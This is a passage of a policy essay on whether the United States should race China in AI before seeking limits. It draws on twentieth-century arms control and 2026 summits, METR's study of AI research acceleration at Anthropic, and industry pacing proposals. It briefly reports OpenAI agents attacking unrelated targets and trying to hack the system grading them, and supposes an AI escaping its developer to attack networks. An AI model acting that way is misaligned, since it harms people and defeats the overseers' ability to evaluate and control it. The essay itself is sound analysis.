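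Singer describes the science of verification as nascent and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. Some of the necessary institutions already exist. Chinese regulators require companies to register their models and have them tested, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says this has not dramatically slowed innovation. Amodei has suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to their internal models and logs. But each government would have to let the other's inspectors, or inspectors the other trusted, into its most valuable companies.

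Inspections can reduce the commitment problem. If China could detect American cheating within weeks, it could resume racing before it had fallen far behind, so the United States would gain less by breaking the agreement. But inspections can't remove the problem, because they can show whether a country is keeping an agreement today but not what it will demand once it is stronger.

### The talks of 2026

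When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China had held no official talks on AI safety for two years. The two leaders agreed to start new talks, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that the White House presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine about how the two powers should get along.

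Before the next summit, people disagreed about whether the talks should involve bargaining at all. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the governments define urgent safety concerns, share research and consider slowing down. Thorbecke, more modestly, wanted each side to learn what the other feared and what it was doing about it. She wanted to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest and warned against using existential risks as bargaining chips.

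Her advice conflicts with any plan to trade chips for limits. Separate talks are probably better for sharing warnings, because neither side has to wonder whether a warning is a negotiating tactic. They are less suited to getting a major concession, since neither side can offer much in exchange.

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. According to the White House, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI system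 escaped its developer's control and attacked the other country's networks. But the channel doesn't require anyone to build AI more slowly.

Only about a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported. He may have seen no contradiction, since a government can want an emergency telephone line without wanting joint rules. Even so, China had little reason to expect the dialogue to lead to limits on American companies.

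Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set some minimum safeguards. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he didn't define it. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence and lists no such agreement. The table compares the two sides' accounts, including the Chinese foreign ministry's as EconoTimes reported it.

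| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | No major military action without human involvement | AI should always remain under human control; no mention of military use |
| What the leaders settled | An agreement between Trump and Xi | Xi's call for more communication and coordination on safety |
| International rules | Trump opposes global regulation that could stifle AI | Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence; no specific mechanism |
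| Chips | Tighter controls, with the H200 still the best chip China can buy | No mention |

The two accounts are compatible, because keeping AI under human control would include keeping humans in charge of weapons. But a promise is hard to enforce if only one government has announced it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how the promise would work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a military could keep a person in the process who approved whatever the AI recommended.

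Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on safety. This is some evidence that China will discuss AI even while the United States restricts its access to chips. It is little evidence of whether China, under the same pressure, would accept limits that slow its AI development, because neither side announced any such limits in Shenzhen.

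Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, and that the promise about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". By his account, the United States did not give up any of its lead in exchange for the promise. A shared fear of accidental war explains the promise at least as well as American strength does.

The talks are a poor test of Anthropic's claim about a large lead, since American models were probably only about six months ahead. They are also a poor test of whether China would refuse limits, because the United States never offered to slow down if China did the same. In public, Trump was more opposed to international rules than Xi was. Xi may have risked little by supporting them, since he could expect Trump to say no, and an American offer would have tested whether his support was sincere.

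Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce at that meeting, but it mentions no further plans for AI.

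## What happened when states tried to negotiate limits from strength?

The history of arms control is a better test than the 2026 talks of whether a rival accepts limits from a much stronger opponent. Four times in the twentieth century, the United States had or planned to build a lead in an important weapon, and had a chance to negotiate limits on it. In each case we can ask how large the lead was, how long it lasted, whether the United States used it to seek limits, and whether the rival accepted.

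### Battleships, 1921–1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battleships. According to the U.S. Navy, President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added more than 50 first-line ships to the American fleet, taking it past Britain's. His successor, Warren Harding, at first wanted to finish the warships already in the American programme. In December 1920 he called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

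Less than a year later, Harding's Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, 15 of them old and 15 still under construction. He asked Britain and Japan to scrap ships as well, and proposed that nobody build new ones for ten years. The treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of such ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted lower limits.

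The American lead was mostly still to come. Britain still had the larger fleet but was deep in debt, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. The United States could probably have outbuilt both if Congress had paid for the ships. But Congress might well have refused, since voters had just rejected Wilson's agenda, including his naval programme, and arms limitation was popular. Hughes may have given up ships that the United States would never have finished.

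Britain gained equality with a country that could have overtaken it. Japan's reasons for accepting a smaller navy than its most likely enemy's are less obvious. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its messages to its delegates and learned that it would settle for 60%. In return, the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet would then have had no secure place near Japan to repair and refuel, so a smaller Japanese navy could still defend its own waters.

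This promise reduced the commitment problem by making it harder for the United States to exploit its strength later. It was also part of a wider settlement. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) describes the American objective as improving policies in the Far East to make war in the Pacific less likely, so that countries could then limit their arms.

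Of the four cases, this one best supports the race-then-restrain position. A country with the resources to win a race used them to get its rivals to accept limits. The American lead in compute is also a lead in resources, and the United States could offer to leave part of it unused. But Hughes made his offer before the United States had built the ships it needed to win the race, and he gave up the chance of winning it against Britain.

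The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed to build cruisers instead until another treaty in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio of warships it allowed Japan, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits expired at the end of 1936, after nearly 15 years.

### The atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

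The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945. Two of the officials who oversaw its wartime research, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. After that, they thought, countries could be secure only if they agreed to prevent secret research and surprise attacks. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others developed this idea in a March 1946 report, which became the basis of the American proposal at the United Nations.

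Bernard Baruch presented that proposal on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An international authority would control nuclear production and research everywhere and send inspectors into every country. No government could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

The order of the steps mattered as much as their content. Other countries would first accept the authority, its inspectors and a system of punishments. Once these were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over its knowledge of how to make them.

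The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order five days later. He proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons and requiring countries to destroy all their bombs within three months of its taking effect. They would work out enforcement separately. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have given up its whole advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

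Each proposal required the other side to take the risk first. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union open its laboratories and uranium mines to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have had the factories and scientists to make more. The Soviet government also objected that the authority would decide by majority vote, outside the Security Council. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which presents the Soviet view, says that the majority clearly belonged to the United States. Gromyko rejected the plan on 24 July.

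The United States' monopoly on atomic bombs gave it less bargaining power than one might expect. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. It tested two more in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations. Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, had warned President Truman in September 1945 that Soviet distrust would grow if the United States negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He wanted to approach Moscow directly and early instead.

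Stimson's approach might not have worked either. Stalin had ordered an all-out atomic programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, using a design its spies had obtained from the American project. The American monopoly had lasted four years, as Bush and Conant had predicted.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues compared Baruch's plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance, with the more successful Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then both superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting any. Boudreaux thinks an AI agreement on a similar basis is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make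 AI stable and how restraint would benefit them all.

### Waiting for a stronger position

The United States did not seek a deal quickly after it lost its monopoly. In February 1950 the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, said the country was trying to create "situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement", as the Otago Daily Times' *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression* (1950) reported. He thought agreements with the Soviet Union were sound only when they recorded existing facts. Moscow had lifted its blockade of Berlin, for example, only when the blockade no longer helped it.

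Acheson was willing to discuss any particular dispute, but he would not initiate new talks. He argued that they would raise false hopes, which the United States could satisfy only with huge concessions (Ashburton Guardian's *Cold War* (1950)). He thought the democracies first had to rebuild their economies, strengthen their defences and stand together. This is close to the proposal to win the AI race first and negotiate limits afterwards, although Acheson wanted strength to resist Soviet expansion in general, not mainly to limit a weapon.

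Acheson wanted strength to achieve a great deal. Love's State Department memo, *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (1950), lists seven areas in which he wanted Soviet leaders to cooperate, including free elections in a united Germany, Austria and Korea, an end to the use of force to keep satellite governments in power, and effective control of atomic energy. The memo also quotes him as expecting working agreements once the West had eliminated "all of these areas of weakness". A government that takes this condition literally will always have a reason to wait, because some weakness will remain.

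Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international relations, studied what happened next in *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). She wrote that the phrase had haunted Western diplomacy since 1950. She thought it appealed to Americans because it combined an optimistic theory of diplomacy as compromise with a pessimistic one of diplomacy as war by other means. The race-then-restrain position may appeal to people for a similar reason, since those who fear AI can hope for an agreement while those who fear China can hope to win.

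Bell argued that the West missed its best chance to negotiate. As James Richardson explains her thesis in a chapter of Ball and Lee's *Power and International Relations* (2014), Western leaders were so intent on absolute military strength that they overlooked how strong their overall position already was in the early to mid-1950s. Winston Churchill was eager to explore negotiations, but Acheson was sceptical, and his successor, John Foster Dulles, thought any negotiation dangerous. By the early 1960s, skilful Soviet diplomacy had narrowed the agenda to whether West Berlin would keep its special status. The Kirkus review of *Negotiation from Strength* quotes Bell's judgement that by 1960 the West's negotiating position was "much inferior" to that of 1950.

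She thought bad judgement was only part of the reason. As Michael Wesley explains in the same volume, she concluded that an alliance of democracies could neither build the strength it wanted nor choose the right time to use it. When the West was relatively strongest, American domestic politics kept Dulles from negotiating. A coalition of democracies with a lead in AI would face the same difficulty, and might have months instead of years to overcome it.

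Bell also observed that governments are more motivated to avoid losses than to make gains. If so, a country will resist giving up what it already has more strongly than its rival will press for it. A leading country that waits to negotiate until it is stronger may find that its rival has meanwhile acquired more to defend.

Nobody can be sure that the Soviet Union would have accepted reasonable terms in the 1950s. It did agree in 1955 to withdraw from Austria, which became neutral, so some bargains were possible. Acheson's supporters can reply that Western strength made the Austrian agreement possible, and that Western Europe stayed free while the West waited. But defending Europe was a different aim from waiting for the strength to negotiate, and achieving it doesn't rule out that the West missed its chance for arms control.

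### Multiple warheads, 1968–1974

In the late 1960s, the United States learned how to put several nuclear warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology called MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). It gives an advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and every warhead destroys its target. With one warhead per missile, an attacker must use all 1,000 missiles to destroy the enemy's. With three warheads per missile, it needs only 334 and has 666 left. In a crisis, each country would therefore have a reason to fire before the other.

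American strength had already delayed talks about missiles in general, because Soviet leaders wanted to catch up before they negotiated. Kieninger (2016) tells this history from American archives in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze, which the Soviet Union rejected because it would have kept the Soviets behind. President Lyndon Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, to begin talks when they met in 1967, but Kosygin kept changing the subject. The United States had 1,054 long-range land-based missiles that year, while its planners expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by mid-1968.

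For several years, a large advantage was the reason there were no talks, which counts against Anthropic's claim that the prospects for engagement are best when the American advantage is large.

In 1969, when the two sides were nearly equal, the United States had a new lead to trade. It had first tested MIRVs in August 1968, and the Soviet Union had none. A ban also seemed possible to verify, but only until testing ended. Satellites or radar could detect flight tests, but after those were finished, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried, and the Soviet Union refused inspections.

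Gerard Smith, who ran the American arms control agency, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union "stop where we are". They would freeze their missile launchers and ban MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile, each able to hit a separate target) and the anti-missile defences that MIRVs could overwhelm. His agency warned that the Soviet Union could have eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978. Four hundred such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, enough to threaten the whole American land-based force. Even some of the staff of Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, liked the plan.

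Nixon refused to let Smith offer it. He remembered that the United States had been far ahead during the Cuban missile crisis, and wanted to keep at least a technological advantage. "We are not gonna freeze ourselves," he said in 1971.

Congress wanted a ban, so in April 1970 the White House proposed one that it expected the Soviet Union to reject. The proposal required on-site inspections and banned testing and deployment but not production. The United States could have gone on making a weapon it had largely tested, while the Soviet Union could not have tested one at all. Soviet negotiators replied with a ban on production and deployment that had no inspections and allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up. Once the United States finished its tests that summer, a test ban would have restricted only the Soviet Union.

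In a 1983 essay, Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger gave other reasons for going ahead with MIRVs. He wrote that they were the only offensive programme with funding at a time when the Vietnam War had made new weapons unpopular, that he had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and that Soviet negotiators had ignored hints about a ban. The first reason is partly convincing, because the number of Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the negotiations (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*), while the American number stayed the same.

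The explanation about hints is less convincing, because Smith's delegation had no authority to raise MIRVs or even to explore Soviet views on them. Michael Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered Kissinger joking that it was clever of Moscow to suggest banning something only the Americans had. A 2016 essay on the same site concludes that the United States wanted freedom of action and that verification problems were not the main obstacle. Still, Kieninger concedes that we don't know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's plan, because nobody offered it.

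The arms agreement of May 1972 limited missile launchers but not MIRVs or the number of warheads, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history. By the White House's count, the United States had about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet Union 3,700. Kissinger assured senators that this lead would last the agreement's five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in the summer of 1973, five years after the United States, and began to deploy them in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At that rate, it would have closed a 2,200-warhead gap in less than four and a half years if the United States had added none.

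The United States tried to negotiate as its advantage disappeared. In May 1973, just before the Soviet tests, Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, for a freeze that would have prevented the tests but let the United States keep the MIRVs on its land-based missiles. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately described the American position as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he proposed unequal limits in America's favour, but Brezhnev insisted on equal ones. That November, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford provisionally agreed that each country could put MIRVs on 1,320 launchers, a ceiling high enough for both to keep building. A few days later Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought harder about "the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970.

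The same negotiations also provide evidence for bargaining from strength. The Soviet Union wanted to avoid an expensive race in anti-missile defences, and Nixon's planned system, which the Senate approved by a single vote in 1969, gave it a reason to negotiate about them. In 1971 it agreed to combine limits on defences with some limits on offensive missiles, which it had wanted to postpone. The 1972 treaty allowed each country two defensive sites. The United States had offered to restrict a defensive system it had barely begun to build, as Hughes had done with warships in 1921, whereas with MIRVs it tried to keep the weapon and still obtain the limit.

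### Missiles in Europe, 1979–1987

In the next case, NATO started out behind the Soviet Union, which in the late 1970s was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had no similar land-based missile. On 12 December 1979, NATO (1979) announced both that it would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and that the United States would meanwhile offer to negotiate limits on missiles of this kind. If the talks succeeded, NATO might need fewer missiles or none.

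In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused to scrap missiles it had already deployed in exchange for missiles NATO had not yet deployed. In November 1983 the first American missiles arrived in Western Europe and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Both countries had also admitted each other's inspectors, which the Soviet Union had refused to do in the 1970s.

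Supporters of bargaining from strength have a good case here. The Soviet Union accepted in 1987 almost exactly what it had rejected in 1981, after NATO had carried out its threat. The American missiles could hit Soviet territory within minutes, whereas the SS-20 couldn't reach the United States, so Moscow benefited from removing both. ENRS's *NATO's double-track decision* goes further. It claims that the Soviet leadership could neither give up its missiles nor keep up with NATO's technology, and that the 1979 decision marked the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union as a superpower.

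But the deployment initially ended the talks. Gorbachev's predecessors faced NATO's missiles for more than a year without accepting Reagan's proposal. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, and he feared a Western attack less than they had. For a time he refused to sign unless the United States also limited its research on missile defence in space. He dropped that condition in February 1987, although Reagan had not given up the research. The balance of missiles does not explain that change very well.

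Knowing how the Cold War ended can also distort historians' judgment of Western policy. The London Review of Books' *The United States and the End of the Cold War* says that, given the result, we should initially presume that the West acted correctly. That is a reasonable starting point, but a policy can succeed through luck, and this one carried a risk of war that is easier to forget because no war happened.

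Bell herself later gave Reagan some credit. She thought his harsh words, and above all his plans for missile defence, left the Soviet Union unable to compete or concede, while his milder actions kept the confrontation from becoming a war. Wesley doubts this because he can't see why experienced Soviet leaders would have panicked at Reagan's words and been calmed by his actions.

The most plausible explanation combines the two. Without NATO's missiles, Gorbachev would have had little reason to destroy his own, but both sides would probably have kept theirs for years if he hadn't come to power. If so, NATO's strength made a good agreement possible but didn't determine when it would come. NATO could safely wait eight years for an agreement, but if Amodei's estimate is right, powerful AI might arrive long before a similar change of leadership in Beijing.

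### The four cases compared

| Case | How large was the lead? | Did the United States use it to seek limits? | Did the rival accept? | How long did the lead last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Large, but mostly in ships not yet built | Yes; it offered to scrap 30 ships | Yes; Britain got equality and Japan 60% | The US gave it up in 1922; the limits lasted until 1936 |
| Atomic bombs | A monopoly, with about nine bombs in mid-1946 | Yes, but it would keep its bombs until controls worked | No | 4 years |
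| MIRVs | 5 years, from first test to first test | Not seriously until the Soviet Union was about to test | It rejected unequal limits and provisionally accepted equal ones | 5 years for the monopoly; the lead in warheads then shrank |
| Missiles in Europe | None; NATO was behind | Yes; it threatened to deploy and offered talks together | Yes, after 8 years and under a new leader | No lead to lose; the treaty lasted until 2019 |

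Rivals accepted limits when the United States was willing to give up a weapon it had or was about to have, and when the limits were equal or came with some protection for the weaker side. The two monopolies the United States already held, in atomic bombs and MIRVs, produced no limits while they lasted. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the United States didn't choose at random when to negotiate. It may have made generous offers when it was less confident of staying ahead. But that would also count against the plan to gain a large lead first, because a confident leader would then be the least likely to offer terms its rival could accept.

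### How AI differs from these weapons

Unlike battleships and warheads, AI has commercial value. The 1921 limit on battleships saved money for every government that accepted it, but a limit on AI would reduce companies' income and might slow economic growth. Private companies also own the most advanced AI. Hughes could offer to scrap ships that his own government owned, but an American president would have to restrain several companies before making a similar offer. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), organisations like the United Nations are often poorly suited to direct participation by private companies, and often strongly opposed to it.

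AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific, unevenly distributed materials. Stalin's spies obtained a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still needed years to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. A country with enough chips could use stolen model weights almost immediately, and distillation doesn't require theft. A lead of four or five years, like those in atomic bombs and MIRVs, would therefore be hard to maintain in AI models, although a lead in compute might last that long.

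Limits on AI would probably be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over 50 years of international monitoring and more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. AI has no comparable record, though inspectors could borrow some of the methods. The history of MIRVs suggests that inspectors should start early, because a large training run, like a flight test, may be easier to detect than the finished product.

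Sharing safety methods may be difficult too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes work by Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. More complex technology required closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Methods for controlling advanced AI are likely to be complex, and some would help a rival build better systems.

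AI may endanger the country that builds it, whereas battleships and MIRVs were dangerous mainly because a rival might use them. If Tegmark is right that AGI would escape its developers' control, the leading country would have reason to stop even if its rival didn't promise to do the same, and each country would gain from the other's restraint. That should make an agreement easier to reach than any in the table, but only if both governments believe in the danger, which is harder to see than a nuclear explosion.

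A country that leads in AI might also use its AI to extend that lead, something it could not do with warheads. The American monopoly on MIRVs did not help American engineers design the next missile, so the Soviet Union could catch up by doing what the United States had done. With recursive self-improvement, the leading country might pull further ahead every month. This is the best reason to think that a lead in AI could last longer than the atomic monopoly did. That prospect would also give China a stronger reason to refuse second place than Stalin or Brezhnev had.

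## When would the racing stop and the restraint begin?

If a country can use AI to extend its lead every month, it always has a reason to race for one more month. A plan to race first and restrain later therefore needs a trigger, a condition under which the government will change course. Cold War leaders struggled to find one. Acheson wanted to wait until the West had no areas of weakness left, and Nixon refused to give up missiles with multiple warheads while only the United States had them.

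### Why the trigger is hard to fix in advance

The most natural trigger for restraint is the size of the lead. The United States could promise, for example, to slow down once its models were 12 months ahead of China's. But estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from about three to eight months, and none covered secret projects. Officials who wanted to keep racing could choose the lowest estimate and say the lead was still too small.

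A government could instead wait until AI reached a dangerous level of capability, but that is hard to measure too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The benefits and risks of racing both grow as AI improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of racing brings the leader a benefit of 2 and an expected harm of 1, so it races. A year later both figures have doubled, to 4 and 2, and so has the net gain from another month. If benefits and risks keep growing at the same rate, the leader will never have a reason of its own to stop. It will stop only if the risks grow faster than the benefits, and the benefits are usually easier to see.

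Small risks also add up. A 2% chance of disaster might seem tolerable in any one month, but repeated every month for two years, it comes to about 38%.

The people who would have to stop racing also benefit from continuing. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one third of American wealth is in those shares. If a president ordered a slowdown and savings fell, voters might blame the president.

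Even a company that cares about safety has a reason to stay ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He thinks this works best when Anthropic leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this reasoning, the company with the best safety practices should be especially reluctant to give up its lead.

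### The nearest thing to a numerical trigger

None of the six texts that set out the position gives a number at which racing should end. Aschenbrenner mentions two years and Anthropic 12 to 24 months, but only as leads to aim for. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear, but deciding when it is clear is a matter of judgement. Anthropic describes the democracies' task as largely to avoid squandering their advantage, and that task has no obvious end.

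Anthropic has a numerical threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version. The company meets the threshold if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than more compute. This measures one company's speed, not a country's lead, but it shows how well a number might work as a trigger.

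Anthropic invited METR to investigate the pace of its AI development. From mid-August to late October, a small team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the company seemed to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

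METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. The company did not immediately comment when the Associated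 Press asked about it.

It was hard to tell whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

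METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company had already met it.

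Informed people couldn't agree whether Anthropic had passed the threshold, even with a written definition and access to the company's data. A trigger based on the lead over China would be harder to judge, because METR can't interview the staff of a secret Chinese project.

Measurement also takes time. METR published its review 16 weeks after the date of the July models. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in more than seven months. By most estimates, the whole American lead is shorter than that. A government could allow for the delay by setting a lower threshold, but it would then have to act on weaker evidence.

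Cotra explains why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice as much work. Suppose more compute and better methods each used to supply half of progress. If compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute requires about nine times as much work. Cotra allows for uncertainty and for good ideas getting harder to find, and arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12.

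If this acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is far from certain, since the calculation rests on a rough model and an uncertain doubling. But some forecasters had underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A government that waited for a clear sign might have very little time to act.

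### Calls to slow down in the summer and autumn of 2026

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They did not make this conditional on the US winning the race first. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording.

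Anthropic had similar reasons for not stopping alone. It said that a pause by a single developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it thought was missing. This didn't satisfy Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

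Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had thought it untenable to slow AI substantially, but now he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He changed his mind because he had seen faster progress since the summer and because OpenAI's agents had carried out an attack in July. The agents had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group, and trying to hack the system that was grading them. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every leading company to act as if the July attack had happened to it.

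His plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones where possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

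Amodei adds that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order. None of them depends on reaching a particular lead over China. He expects coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety while the United States keeps its lead. He still cares about that lead, but he no longer makes a bigger one a condition for restraint.

In a CBS interview the next day, the presenter asked Amodei whether outside evaluators could keep up with such fast-moving technology. *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese-language account by 龙, reports his answer that the evaluators could say how fast they were able to go, and that this might help to set the speed limit. This principle is sensible because it ties the pace to people's ability to check the work, not to the rival's position. But deciding how slow is slow enough still takes judgement, and a company in a hurry could ask for faster evaluators.

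In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. The American government chose a much weaker approach. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to possible future laws.

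Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Despite their different views, both could welcome the accord because it leaves companies to police themselves and doesn't settle whether anyone has to slow down.

### The November plan

Amodei published Part 2 on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposes American legislation based on five principles.

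1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
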